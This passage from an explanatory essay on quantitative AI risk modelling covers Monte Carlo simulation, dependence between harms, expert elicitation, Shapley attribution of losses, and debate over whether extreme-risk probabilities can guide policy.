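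Listing only direct causes keeps the model manageable. Thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion possible combinations, but if no event has more than three direct causes, an analyst needs at most 240 probabilities. The main restriction is that the arrows can't form a loop. To represent feedback, such as fraud that overloads a team and so encourages more fraud, the analyst has to add a copy of the network for each week or month.

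### Simulating many years

Larger networks, with losses that vary in size, are usually too complicated to solve by hand. *Monte Carlo simulation* uses random numbers instead:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.1, the tool spreads this year.
2. Draw another number for breaches. The wave happens if the number is below 0.6 in a year with the tool, or below 0.05 in a year without it. Do the same for fraud, with 0.5 and 0.05.
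3. Record the loss.
4. Repeat for 10,000 simulated years and count how often the loss exceeds each amount.

The counts produce an *exceedance curve*, a graph of the probability that the total loss will exceed each possible amount. Some points on the city's curve follow, alongside results for waves that are equally frequent but have no common cause and don't interact.

| Loss in a year | With the links | Without the links |
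|---|---|---|
| More than £10 million | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| More than £25 million | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| More than £40 million | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| More than £75 million | 3.2% | 0 |

The links make a year with any loss slightly less likely and a very bad year much more likely. They also raise the average loss from £4.95 million to £6.56 million, entirely because of the extra cost when the waves coincide.

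With 10,000 simulated years, the 3.2% estimate will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. Simulating more years would reduce that error but would not correct a wrong input. If the tool's yearly chance could be anything from 5% to 20%, the chance of both waves could be anything from 1.7% to 6.2%, however many years are simulated.

### Where institutions stop coping

Turning an exceedance curve into an estimate of systemic risk requires deciding how much harm institutions can absorb. The earlier example has 100 stressors, each with a 1% chance per year of a serious episode. We can compare the version in which the stressors are independent with the one in which one year in 20 is bad for all of them. For simplicity, the comparison treats all the episodes in a year as simultaneous, which overstates the strain when they are spread out.

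| Number of episodes that overwhelms institutions | Independent stressors | One bad year in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.0000076% | 4.7% |
| 20 | Practically 0 | 0.5% |

Raising the limit from 5 to 10 makes failure about 45,000 times less likely if the stressors are independent. If they all worsen in the same bad years, the same increase barely helps, because a typical bad year brings about 15 episodes, more than either limit. In that case, raising the limit from 10 to 20 removes nearly nine-tenths of the risk.

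Prevention depends on the same facts. The next table compares two remedies, assuming one bad year in 20.

| Remedy | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Halve every stressor's chance, in good and bad years | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.0002% |
| Halve the chance of a bad year | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

A country that can handle only four episodes should try to prevent bad years, for example by getting widely used software patched before attackers exploit it. A country that can handle nine would gain more from making each stressor less likely, if the two remedies cost the same. With independent stressors and a limit of 5, halving each stressor's probability would cut the risk from 0.34% to about 0.016%.

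Extra capacity would not help if a single fault set off all 100 stressors at once, as in the beta-factor model. Only preventing the fault or stopping it from reaching everyone would help.

### How far the AI methods go

Few published AI methods attempt this kind of calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) observes that public attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Two methods go further than most.

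*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Assessors work through a long list of an AI system's features, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and access to tools, and write scenarios in which each could cause harm. They assign each scenario one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands are deliberately wide to avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence supports.

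The method includes a set of "propagation operators" that describe how harm spreads or grows. Four of them bear directly on aggregation:

- *Accumulation:* small harms add up over time to a major one.
- *Correlation:* many users or copies of a system make related decisions, which causes harm that a test of one case wouldn't show.
- *Accrual:* a severe event that is unlikely in the short term becomes fairly likely over a longer period.
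- *Compounding:* harm appears only when other problems or unusual conditions are also present.

In one example, many healthcare providers adopt diagnostic systems with the same bias, and medical practice then adapts to rely on them. Small errors build up until whole groups of patients are worse off. Operators such as "accumulation" help assessors think of such scenarios, but they are not formulas. An assessor who applies one writes a new scenario and estimates its severity and likelihood, usually by structured judgement.

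The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of features and the highest level overall. It doesn't add risk levels together, so 100 scenarios at level 4 score the same as one. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that low ratings wouldn't dilute high ones, which is a good reason not to average the ratings but doesn't rule out adding them. The workbook can also sort scenarios into six kinds of societal damage, including governance breakdown and critical infrastructure failure, but it doesn't combine the damage across them.

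Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, get closer to a total for a single kind of harm. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into parts that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI capability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
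5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network by Monte Carlo simulation.

For cyberattacks, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000, the expected damage is $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 50%, the success rate by 50% and the damage per success by 20%, the total more than triples to $32.4 million, even though no single factor rises by more than 50%.

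Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the best AI models of October 2025 raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. All four factors contributed to the increases, and none was consistently the most important. The results are now more than a year out of date, and the researchers warn against using the exact numbers for decisions.

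Neither method produces a total across domains. The cyber study models each scenario separately, and the methodology paper does not claim to cover diffuse risks that build up through cascades, such as disruption of the labour market. The nine scenarios are all measured in dollars, so an analyst could add their expected losses after removing any overlap. To estimate the chance of a very bad year, the analyst would also need to know how often the scenarios happen together. The analyst could treat the benchmark score as one common cause, because a more capable model may help all nine kinds of attacker.

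Each run of the simulation draws one possible value for every uncertain input and calculates the expected damage, so the spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average year, not how much actual years vary. In the city example, if the tool's yearly chance is between 5% and 20%, the average loss is between £4.6 million and £10.5 million. A curve made from those averages would show no chance of losing more than £11 million, although the chance of losing £100 million is at least 1.7%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the total where extreme losses are important, and recommend modelling tail risk separately. An analyst could do this by adding a second loop that simulates many individual years for each set of inputs.

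### Asking experts

When there are few records, experts have to estimate the probabilities. The cyber study used a procedure called IDEA, in which experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons as a group, and then revise their estimates privately. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

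Collecting expert estimates is slow. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to provide about 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. Experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, and the expert may have overlooked the earlier figure. In a separate check, the researchers secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That is reassuring, but the check involved only one reviewer and planted errors.

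For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different security specialists. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The five simulated specialists are also likely to share the model's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

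Dependence is harder to ask about than a single probability. There are at least three ways to phrase the question:

- *Correlation:* "On a scale from −1 to 1, how closely are breaches and fraud related?"
- *Conditional probability:* "If there is a breach wave this year, what is the chance of a fraud wave?"
- *Concordance:* "Pick two years at random. If the first has more breaches, what is the chance that it also has more fraud?"

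An analyst can convert one kind of answer into another. If the two quantities follow bell curves, a concordance of c implies a correlation of sin(π(c − 0.5)), so an answer of two-thirds means a correlation of 0.5. For two events that each have probability p, the correlation is

(conditional probability − p)/(1 − p)

The correlation of about 0.10 between any two of the hundred stressors means that if one occurs, the chance of the other rises from 1% to about 11%. Experts are less likely to dismiss an elevenfold increase than a correlation of 0.10.

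In *Assessing Dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) ran two experiments comparing six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers, and people found it the easiest. Experience with the quantities helped somewhat, as did averaging the answers from several methods. These results are encouraging for subjects where people have seen many examples, but few experts have seen even one year in which many AI harms occurred together.

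Answers about separate pairs can also contradict one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then any answer below 0.62 for A and C is inconsistent with the first two. A hundred stressors form 4,950 pairs, which is too many to ask about, and pairwise correlations don't determine the chance of an extreme year. It is more practical to ask experts what could make many stressors occur in the same year, how often that might happen, and how much it would raise the chance of each stressor. Their answers can go directly into a network as a common cause and its effects.

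### Dividing the total among its causes

One way to estimate how much of the total each contributor is responsible for is to remove it and see how much the total falls. These reductions can add up to more than the total, because each includes the cost of that contributor's overlap with the others. In the city, removing the tool cuts the expected loss by £3.94 million, removing breaches by £3.71 million, and removing fraud by £4.46 million. Together these come to £12.1 million, nearly twice the actual total of £6.56 million.

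*Shapley values*, from game theory, divide a total without counting anything twice. An analyst adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each one the average of what it adds. There are six possible orders here. The tool adds nothing when it comes first, because it causes no loss without breaches or fraud. It adds £1.1 million when it comes after breaches alone, £1.35 million after fraud alone, and £3.94 million when it comes last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its share is

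(0 + 0 + 1.1 + 1.35 + 3.94 + 3.94)/6 = £1.72 million

| Contributor | Reduction if removed (£ million) | Shapley share (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tool | 3.94 | 1.72 |
| Breaches | 3.71 | 2.11 |
| Fraud | 4.46 | 2.73 |
| Sum | 12.11 | 6.56 |

The Shapley shares would suit a regulator who wants to divide a compensation fund's costs among industries. A mayor who has money to fix only one problem should use the middle column. 100 contributors can be ordered in far too many ways to calculate them all, so analysts average over a random sample of orders. The shares also usually change when someone splits one contributor into two, as does the result of applying a de minimis threshold, so the list of contributors needs to be settled in advance.

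### What a usable estimate needs

An estimate needs to specify which outcome it covers, because "catastrophe" can mean anything from an overloaded fraud team to the end of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. These can overlap, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another, and evidence that AI could cause severe disruption establishes less than evidence for any of the three. The hundred-stressor calculation estimates the chance that a country's institutions face more emergencies than they can handle, not the chance of extinction.

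The estimate also needs a baseline without AI. The cyber study took its baselines largely from data that predate criminals' widespread use of AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect attacks without AI to become difficult to identify as AI becomes part of ordinary operations. Researchers may then have to get baselines from experiments in which some participants have AI and others don't.

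Assessors need to state their assumptions about dependence. Jackson and colleagues found that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Assessors who can't measure dependence can still publish the result under several assumptions. For the hundred stressors and a limit of 5, they would report 0.34% if the stressors are independent and 5.0% if they share one bad year in 20. Reporting only one figure would hide the most important uncertainty, which is how the stressors depend on each other.

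Sensitivity tests show which unknowns matter most to the estimate. In the city, raising the tool's yearly chance from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the chance of both waves, from 3.2% to 6.2%. Lowering the chance of each wave without the tool from 5% to 4% reduces the chance of both only slightly, from 3.2% to 3.1%. The city should therefore spend its research budget on finding out how often such tools appear. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the Shapley ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers.

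Finally, assessors have to compare the estimates with what happens. This is nearly impossible for the rarest outcomes. A decade without a bad year is 90% likely if bad years come once in 100 years and 60% likely if they come once in 20, so observing one hardly distinguishes the two rates. Assessors can check the intermediate steps much sooner, for example by predicting next month's breach reports, the length of a help desk's queue, or how much an AI model helps novices in a controlled trial. They can also revise the risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, instead of waiting for an annual review.

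The combined estimate still leaves out harms that nobody has listed, so several workshop participants thought current models may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a government choose between remedies, but it can't show that a system is safe.

### The objection from false precision

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this approach for the most extreme risks. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability. Car insurers count similar past events, and astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, which has no precedent and no such theory. The third method is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting events that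 are this rare or have never happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend prioritizing resilience, through measures that limit damage and help society recover under many different futures.

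The objection is strongest when there is little evidence, because a detailed model can then make guesses look like measurements. Jackson and colleagues report that people who build such models share this worry. The chance of a very bad year depends most on how often common causes occur, which is also the number based on the fewest observations. A company that wanted a reassuring total could get one by assuming that the harms are independent.

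But many of the harms in this calculation have precedents. Data breaches, fraud, outages and help-desk queues are common enough for forecasters to build a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about extinction doesn't show that estimates of these harms are useless, though it does apply to anyone who uses them to estimate the risk that civilization will collapse.

A government that puts resilience first still needs estimates to decide whether to hire more incident responders, require backup suppliers or fix a shared piece of software. In the hundred-stressor example, raising the limit from 5 to 10 is an excellent investment under one kind of dependence and nearly worthless under another. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that choosing well requires knowing roughly how harms are connected, not whether the total is 4.7% or 2.4%. If the same remedy is best under every plausible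 assumption, the government can adopt it without settling on a probability.

A decision made without a published number still rests on assumptions. A regulator who approves AI systems one at a time, without considering their combined risk, acts as if that risk were small. Murray and colleagues argue that experts can see exactly where they disagree when they give specific estimates instead of using words such as "significant". In the city example, two experts who disagreed about the 3.2% could trace the dispute to how often new attack tools spread, and then look for evidence on that.

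These replies support using combined estimates to compare remedies and decide what to measure next, but not to set a legal limit that allows AI systems at 0.9% and bans them at 1.1%. Even in the city's simple four-part network, the uncertainty is much larger than that difference.
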